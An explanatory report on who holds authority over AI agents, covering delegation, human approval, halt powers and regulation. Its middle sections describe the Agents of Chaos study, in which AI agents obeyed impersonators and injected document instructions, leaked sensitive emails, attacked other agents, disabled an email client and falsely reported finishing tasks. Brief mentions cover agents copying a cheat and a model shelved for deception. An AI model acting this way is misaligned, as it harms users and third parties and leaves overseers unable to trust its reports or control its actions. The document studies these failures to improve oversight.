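OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Earlier editions set out a chain of command that put OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses using its models, then those of users. The new edition follows five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under it, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and instructions are usually the clearest evidence of what people value. This is close to implied authority,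 in which the agent starts from the principal's words and has to work out the rest.

Neither document ranks the user first, although the AI agent usually acts on the user's behalf. There is a reasonable case for this where safety is concerned, since third parties have no say in what a user asks for. But the same ranking could also protect a company's commercial interests, and a shopper can't easily tell which purpose it serves. A company also can't use a ranking to grant authority it doesn't have. For example, OpenAI can train a model to follow a shop's instructions, but that doesn't entitle the shop to spend the shopper's money.

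### Orders from people without authority

Any ranking of whose instructions take priority assumes that the model can identify who is speaking. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with six AI agents running on OpenClaw, four using the Kimi K2.5 model and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Each also had its own storage and a virtual machine on which it could run commands, and the agents used email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, often as "non-owners", people with no administrative authority over the agent they were talking to.

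They often succeeded. According to Cheong and colleagues' account of the study, one AI agent handed over 124 emails containing material such as Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records after a non-owner said the request was urgent. Another gave administrative access to someone who had copied its owner's display name in a new channel. One agent recognised that it should consult its owner about a non-owner's request but complied without doing so. Another followed malicious instructions from a document that outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents and sent unauthorised emails.

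Some of the harm came from disproportionate attempts to be helpful. One AI agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, AI agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. An owner who relied on those reports might approve something that hadn't happened. Under the law of ratification, approval doesn't bind a person who gave it without knowing the important facts.

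The AI agents also refused to help forge an email, rejected some attempts at manipulation, and in one case coordinated with each other over suspicious requests. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often it happens. Their set-up placed no restrictions on tools and let the AI agents rewrite their own operating instructions. Newer Claude models may do better, but even a perfectly obedient model would need better evidence of authority than a display name. A human assistant who gets a strange message from the boss can phone to check, and an AI agent needs an equivalent, such as a credential that a stranger can't copy.

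### Passing a permission down the chain

The problem grows when an AI agent hands part of its task to another. A human agent generally can't appoint a sub-agent. Kolt gives two exceptions: when the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal said or did, that the principal consents, and when an emergency arises and the agent can't reach the principal. AI agents may delegate far more routinely, and the user may never learn how many agents were involved.

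One sensible rule is that nobody can pass on more permission than they have, and each recipient gets only what its part of the task needs. The table shows how this could work for the eggs if the shopper had set a $10 limit.

| Step | What the recipient may do | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper to shopping assistant | Buy a dozen eggs today for up to $10 | A signed mandate with a price cap and an expiry time |
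| Assistant to a price-checking AI sub-agent | Read prices at three shops | A read-only credential with no access to the card |
| Assistant to an ordering AI sub-agent | Place one order | A payment credential that works once, for that basket |
| Shop to payment company | Charge the card | A comparison between the basket and the mandate |

A scoped credential is a digital key that permits only certain actions. The OpenClaw set-up that Shapira and colleagues used can, for example, let an AI agent read its owner's calendar but not change it. This limit holds even if the model misinterprets its instructions, because the calendar service rejects any attempt to add an appointment.

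Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed mandates to record what a user has agreed to let an AI agent buy. The user approves either a particular basket or, for a purchase made later without her, a set of conditions. Her digital signature lets the shop and the payment company check that nobody has altered the mandate since, but it doesn't prove that she read it. With a $10 cap, the $31 order would fail. If the shopper had signed only "the cheapest eggs available today", it might well go through, because the mandate would contain no price limit.

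She should also be able to withdraw the permission. Cancelling the assistant's credential may not be enough if the assistant has already given separate ones to AI sub-agents, so revocation has to cover those too. Short expiry times limit the damage if revocation misses one. If something still goes wrong, a log should show who gave which permission to whom, and what each AI agent did with it. Cheong and colleagues find that today's systems keep records designed for debugging, which may not be enough to reconstruct that history.

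Technical standards are still developing. According to Shapira and colleagues, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that prioritises identity, authorisation and security. Meanwhile, companies are adopting the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can establish that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission was entitled to grant it. At the packaging plant, for example, the discharge into the river would have been unlawful even if the planning software had a valid credential for every pump in the building.

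Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI agent to an identified legal person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal terms as it acts. A register would help in cases like the anonymous AI agent's attack on a software maintainer. Automatic legal checks look much harder, since lawyers can disagree for years over what "reasonable" means. The proposal still needs empirical testing, which Blycha and colleagues list among their open questions.

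### When the user says yes and the platform says no

A shopper can give an AI agent permission to use her account, but the shop owns the website and may not allow the agent to use it. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. Amazon alleged that this was unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute.

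Precedent supported Amazon's case against Perplexity. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western United States) held that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even when users have willingly shared their login details, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. A district court found Amazon likely to succeed and ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off the site while the case continued.

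The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. The anti-hacking law applies to whoever accesses a computer, and the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this reasoning, the user accessed Amazon through her own computer, and Perplexity did not access it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using AI agents.

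Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit isn't over, because the August ruling dealt only with the temporary order and sent the case back to the district court.

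The ruling is also narrow. The judges said they were interpreting "access" under this law on these facts, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as for a civil wrong. Their account of who did what is also debatable, because although the user chooses the task, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the site. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider could become the legally relevant actor if it did enough to assist its users, though nobody knows how much is enough.

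Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether an AI agent may use a platform. If platforms can refuse any agent, they can protect themselves against fraud and overload, but they can also keep out agents that skip their advertisements. Users and AI companies would invest less in making agents work well on a platform that could later shut them out. If users decide, that problem eases, but the AI company has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform or its other customers.

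Zhang and Xu prefer a conditional right of access. A platform would have to admit any AI agent that met set standards, including proof of the user's permission, a way to revoke it and records that others could audit, and could exclude agents that didn't meet them. In their simulations this does better than giving either side full control, but they chose the parameter values for illustration, so the results show only that the scheme could work. Much would depend on who wrote the standards, since a large platform could support requirements that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to meet.

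The Ninth Circuit's ruling creates no such right. In a footnote, the judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service with users. If those terms forbid AI agents, a shopper who uses one to buy eggs may be breaking her contract with Amazon, even though Perplexity's servers controlled where it clicked.

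## When does a person who approves the output really decide?

A shopper who has paid $31 for eggs could tell her AI agent to ask before it buys anything else. The packaging plant could likewise have the night supervisor confirm every purchase and production run. But if the planning system sends her 200 requests a night, each based on stock levels and prices that she has never seen, she will probably approve nearly all of them. The system will then in effect run the plant, even though she has formally approved everything it does.

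Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this problem for bosses and employees. A boss with formal authority can reverse any decision, but often won't if the employee knows much more about it. The employee then has real authority without the formal right to decide.

### The approval model

An agent looks for a project to propose to a principal, who can accept the proposal or choose something else. At first neither knows what any project is worth. Both study the options. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns them with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit of B. The agent's favourite would earn her only αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match.

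If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite. If only the agent learns them, the agent proposes its own favourite and she accepts, because the proposal is worth something to her on average and a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. If neither learns anything, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is what checking costs her in time and effort. This cost rises more and more steeply as E approaches 1.

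Suppose the agent is well informed (e = 0.9) and its interests half match hers (α = 0.5). If she checks carefully enough that E = 0.6, she gets 0.6B + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5B = 0.78B, not counting the effort of checking. If E is only 0.1, she gets 0.1B + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5B = 0.505B. The table also shows what she would get if she gave the agent the final say and could make suggestions only when it had no proposal.

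| Chance that she knows the payoffs | Her gain if she can overrule the agent | Her gain if she can't | Cases that the agent's proposal decides when she can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.6 | 0.78B | 0.51B | 36% |
| E = 0.1 | 0.505B | 0.46B | 81% |

She has the same formal authority in both rows, but the right to overrule is worth 0.27B to her in the first and only 0.045B in the second. This is because the right changes the outcome only when she and the agent both know the payoffs and disagree.

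She should keep checking until a little more would cost as much as it gains, which happens when

(1 − αe)B = g′(E).

In the example, the left side is 0.55B. If a better agent raised α to 0.95, the left side would fall to 0.145B, and it would make sense for her to check much less. A reviewer who stops reading a reliable agent's proposals may therefore be acting rationally, although the occasional bad proposal is then more likely to get through.

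### Overload, urgency and several bosses

Aghion and Tirole identify several things that shift real authority towards the agent, including overload and urgency. A principal with many subordinates has to divide her attention, so each extra one makes it harder to check the others. If a product will soon be obsolete, every week of checking uses up much of the time in which it could earn money, so she gives up and approves sooner. If α, the degree to which the agent's interests match hers, is high enough, she approves without looking.

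Having several bosses can also weaken oversight. If ten partners share the profit equally, each gets only a tenth of the benefit of checking and hopes that somebody else will do it, so they usually check less. But if a little checking takes each partner almost no effort and further checking takes a lot, ten partners may learn more than one would. Bosses who want different things may veto more proposals, or the agent may play them off against each other.

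The principal benefits from losing control in this way because the agent shows more initiative. An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. Suppose α is 0.9 and close checking (E = 0.6) lowers e to 0.4. The principal gets 0.744B. If she halves E to 0.3 and e rises to 0.9, she gets 0.867B and also saves effort. Giving the agent the formal right to decide encourages it further, because the principal can't take the decision back. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm should give its managers somewhat too many subordinates, since an overloaded manager can't interfere much.

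This argument doesn't apply well to software. Rejecting proposals doesn't reduce an AI agent's effort on later ones, so closer checking needn't lower e. Checking still takes the reviewer's time, and an AI agent can produce proposals much faster than an employee can.

### Where the model stops

The model assumes that the agent's favourite project is good for the principal, though not necessarily the best. This stopped being true of the planning system when an upgrade let it find plan C, at least if the company had to pay for the damage to the river. With α at −0.5 and E at 0.1, approving the plans she hadn't read would give the principal 0.1B − 0.405B, a loss of about 0.3B, so she would do better to refuse them.

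Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this limit and note that a principal who fears a harmful project can withhold approval until the agent proves that its proposal isn't harmful. But she needs evidence she can verify, and an AI agent's own report may not qualify, since some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. She may also not know whether α is positive, particularly after an upgrade.

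The model, like the basic principal-agent problem, also leaves out third parties such as the fish farm, because B counts only the principal's profit. Aghion and Tirole mention outsiders only briefly, when discussing the view that courts should hold owners and parent companies more liable when they supervise fewer activities, since they then probably have more real control. They warn that such liability could encourage companies to split off risky operations.

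The model also assumes that the principal either knows the payoffs or knows that she doesn't, but real reviewers can believe they have checked something when they haven't.

### How well people watch machines

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that the aid did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

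A related problem is automation complacency, in which people don't watch the machine closely enough to notice a failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviewed research that had found complacency in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial monitoring. People were worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom failed. The model also predicts less checking when failures are rare, but its principal chooses how much to check, whereas a complacent operator may not realise that her attention has slipped.

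Governments have nevertheless relied heavily on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee governments' use of algorithms. Green concluded that people could not perform the oversight these policies expected, and that a reviewer's presence could make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let the agency and its supplier avoid accountability for it. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval.

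That places the burden on the right party, because the agency decides how many cases each reviewer gets and how much time to allow for them. Green's review came before AI agents were widely used, but more recent evidence about them is no more encouraging.

### What users approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Careful users could have an approval rate that high, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if only one in 200 were dangerous. Finding out whether users really decide requires measuring how many of the dangerous requests they reject.

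Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If we treat the refusal rate as a rough estimate of E, the result is close to the second row of the table.

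Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the difference is very large. Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained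 serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

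Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users decided beforehand which kinds of action an AI agent could always take, never take, or take only after asking. This design blocked less overreach than one that asked users for decisions as the agent worked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the advance rules, 15 ran automatically and users approved the other 133 when the agent asked. These users saw fewer requests about overreaching actions than users of the other designs, but approved a larger share of them. So fatigue from too many requests can't fully explain the approvals. Users may have felt that they had already decided when they wrote the rules, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

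### When a routine yes makes sense

Suppose a programmer gets 200 permission requests, and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. Two of them are mistakes that would each take five minutes to undo. Reading every request would take her 100 minutes and save her ten, so she should click "yes" and fix the mistakes later. If one of the two would delete a customer database, she should read that one, but she needs some way to tell which it is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action. It also warns toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may only reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

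A principal who seldom refuses can also have more influence than one would infer from her record. Aghion and Tirole point out that counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates is misleading, because they don't propose what they expect her to reject. A buyer who knows that the operations director would never approve buying all the paperboard in the region won't suggest it. The director's approval rate could then be 100% even though she effectively controls what buyers propose.

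An AI agent may not respond in the same way. Some of Vaid's AI agents copied a cheat even after seeing a reviewer reject it. A developer can train a model to anticipate objections, but the user clicking "yes" can't assume that her past refusals have had that effect.

The best argument for routine approval is that it leaves time for decisions that people can judge. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for permission, but 39% of plans. A plan describes what the AI agent intends to do and why, which users usually understand better than a line of shell code. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who builds a reputation for stepping in only on important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she could have overruled the smaller decisions and chose not to.

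An organisation could review plans and irreversible actions closely, leave the rest to an automatic check, and occasionally insert a fake dangerous request to test whether reviewers notice. Real authority over routine actions then passes to whoever builds the check. In auto mode that is largely Anthropic, although customers can add their own rules. This arrangement would not necessarily protect outsiders, because a user who weighs her time against the consequences of a mistake has little reason to count damage that someone else will have to repair.

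### Blaming the person nearest the machine

If a reviewer misses a problem, it is easy to identify who approved the output. The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who had only limited control over an automated system often take the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

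One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off backup pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and the gauge the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage and kept the reactor running.

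Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who pulled the nose up when they needed to lower it. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under that standard, a problem with the handover itself doesn't count as a fault in the machine, so the pilot appears to be the only part that failed.

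Operators don't always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display indicated no dose. The technicians couldn't have known, and the public blamed the software. Elish suggests this was partly because months of investigation had identified the manufacturer's error before the accidents became widely known. A few well-known accidents and their press coverage, without experiments on how people assign blame, can't show how common moral crumple zones are. But they are a reason to be suspicious when an early account of an accident names only the operator.

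### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was both developer and deployer, since it had installed its own driving system in a Volvo and was testing it on public roads. The overseer, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency.

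The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions. Its designers hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber relied on Vasquez to act in such an emergency. It had programmed the system to wait one second before emergency braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that would only reduce the severity of a crash it couldn't prevent.

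Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her lawyers, however, said she was looking at a work messaging app while the show played on her personal phone, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty*.

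Uber had made her failure more likely and more dangerous. It had turned off Volvo's emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews it did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it had good reason to expect this kind of lapse.

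The NTSB, which by law doesn't assign blame, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Its chairman, quoted in the trade magazine ISHN, called the crash "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by the company.

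Only Vasquez, the backup driver, faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county, where Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk's office didn't explain why. Meyer (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Almost three years later, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years.

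Elish wrote before Vasquez was charged, but already noted that attention had shifted quickly to her, with Tempe's police chief suggesting within days that Uber was probably not at fault. The outcome only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The only person convicted was the one sitting nearest the machine, but Vasquez had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time. She had far more control than the Therac-25 technicians, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible.

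But she had control only during those few seconds. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited speeds to 25 mph. It also changed its software. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and didn't hit Herzberg. Before the crash, Uber could have put a second person in the car and checked its recordings, but Vasquez could do neither.

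## Who can stop a running system or undo what it produced?

Halt power is both the right and the practical ability to stop a running system. The backup driver in Tempe had it because her brake pedal worked. The packaging plant's night supervisor had it only over the printing lines, because she had no login to cancel the software's orders.

Other people could have stopped the software that weekend if they had known about the problem. The table shows roughly how quickly each could act in a case like the plant's.

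| Holder | What it can stop | How fast | What it must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer (the night supervisor) | The printing lines | Seconds | That the tank is overflowing |
| Deployer (the packaging company) | All use of the software at the plant | Minutes to hours | Which orders and runs the software started |
| Developer (the software firm) | The software at every customer's plant | Hours | Whether other customers face the same danger |
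| Host (the online exchange) | Sales through the company's account | Minutes | Which account the sales come from |
| Company board | A product or a whole project | Days to weeks | What managers and testers have found |
| Regulator | The discharge, or sales of the software | Hours to months | Evidence of danger or a breach of the rules |
| Court | Whatever the law forbids the defendant to do | Days to years | The evidence and arguments of both sides |

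People close to the machine can usually act sooner than a regulator or a court, but they can stop much less of the system. Regulators and courts need somebody to bring them the evidence.

### A stop button for the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse its output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping safely matters because an abrupt stop can be dangerous, as it would be for a self-driving car in the fast lane of a motorway.

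Overseers who have a stop button may still be afraid to use it. The EU AI Act also requires deployers to give overseers the necessary authority. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore release a hiring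 tool in November 2027 and never have to add a stop button, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

The Act would probably never cover the plant's planning software. Its use isn't listed, and the 2026 regulation clarifies that software intended only to optimise performance doesn't count as a safety component. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and nobody intended the software to affect the river.

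### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock markets have had rules on halting automated systems for longer, and the case of the trading firm Knight Capital showed why they were needed. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

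A technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers in Knight Capital's order router. The old code on that server no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders after it had filled a customer's request. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had received warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

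Soon after the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also pooled trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades had come from.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They should have been able to disconnect the router first and investigate afterwards. Knight already had automatic shutdowns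 for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight's trading also affected outside investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by over 10%.

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, because he didn't notice a drafting error in the certificate. Knight paid $12 million to settle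 the charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The EU's rules for algorithmic traders also require a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses (see the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*). The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, which Knight's staff struggled to do. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2017), explained that the firm doesn't need a single button for this, as long as it can cancel the orders.

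The American rule would have helped Knight more because its automatic limit doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem. Cancelling unexecuted orders prevents further losses but doesn't undo completed trades, and Knight was completing about 1,500 trades a second.

### The developer and the host

A developer can usually stop more than any one customer can. *Article 20* of the AI Act, which the EU has also postponed, requires the developer of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. Stopping a system is easy if it runs on the developer's own servers, but close to impossible if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, because people can keep running their copies.

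The developer also has to decide whether a problem at one customer justifies stopping the system for everyone. The software firm might reasonably hesitate to switch off its system at forty factories because of one plant's wash-water tank. It could instead block overnight printing at plants without a tank sensor, but only if its engineers had built the software to let them disable one function at a time.

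Hosts are the companies whose computers or markets a system has to use. Exchanges are hosts with strong powers to stop one. They must be able to suspend a trader's access and cancel its outstanding orders themselves, under a rule that the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, reproduces in its handbook. An exchange can do this when it sees that orders from one account look wrong, even if it doesn't understand the firm's software.

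Hosts can sometimes act when nobody else can be found. Nobody could identify the operator of the AI agent that attacked a software maintainer, but the site hosting the project could still have suspended the agent's account. Companies are also building ways to halt AI agents into the computers that run them. Blycha and colleagues describe a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. However, a host's intervention is crude, because the host can cut off an agent halfway through moving a customer's files without knowing which half has arrived.

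### What a board can halt

A company's directors can cancel a product, but they depend on managers and testers to tell them what is wrong with it. A system is easiest to stop before release, when no customers rely on it and it has done nothing outside the company that needs undoing.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision probably delayed OpenAI by only weeks, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but it is still useful evidence that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a finished model despite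 commercial pressure.

OpenAI had also given a committee of directors formal power to intervene. In October 2025, when it restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, it made safety commitments to California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state. The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own release standards. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

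These commitments address a conflict of interest, since the directors who would have to stop a release are otherwise expected to care about its revenue. They don't fully remove the conflict, because nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. The explicit power to halt applies to releases, but a model can do damage while the company is still testing it internally.

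Boards of companies that only use AI agents face a simpler decision. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director couldn't approve an AI agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority, because publicly reported incidents have made the danger foreseeable. The packaging company's board would have had trouble meeting that standard, because nobody on site at night could revoke the software's authority to buy.

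### Regulators, slow and fast

The European Commission gained powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on 2 August 2026, which EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* lists as the AI Act's general starting date. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, using independent experts if it wishes, and can request access to the source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

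Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a danger at EU level. That condition doesn't apply to a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In principle the Commission could act quickly in an emergency, but it can also begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which suggests a slower process.

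Separate powers cover AI systems, meaning the products built on such models. Under *Article 83*, national authorities can take a high-risk system off the market even for persistent paperwork failures, such as missing technical documentation. The 2026 regulation made the AI Office responsible for most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. It can inspect a company's offices, order the company to explain its system, and act on complaints from outsiders. But it must give the company its preliminary findings before ruling that the company has broken the Act.

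The US government moved much faster in June 2026. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied that evening by disabling both models for all customers.

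Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all releases of leading models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the risk, so its account can't settle whether the order was justified.

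According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. Fox Business noted in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it wasn't clear which changes had persuaded officials. Customers had gone without the models for more than two weeks and still couldn't tell what would trigger another order.

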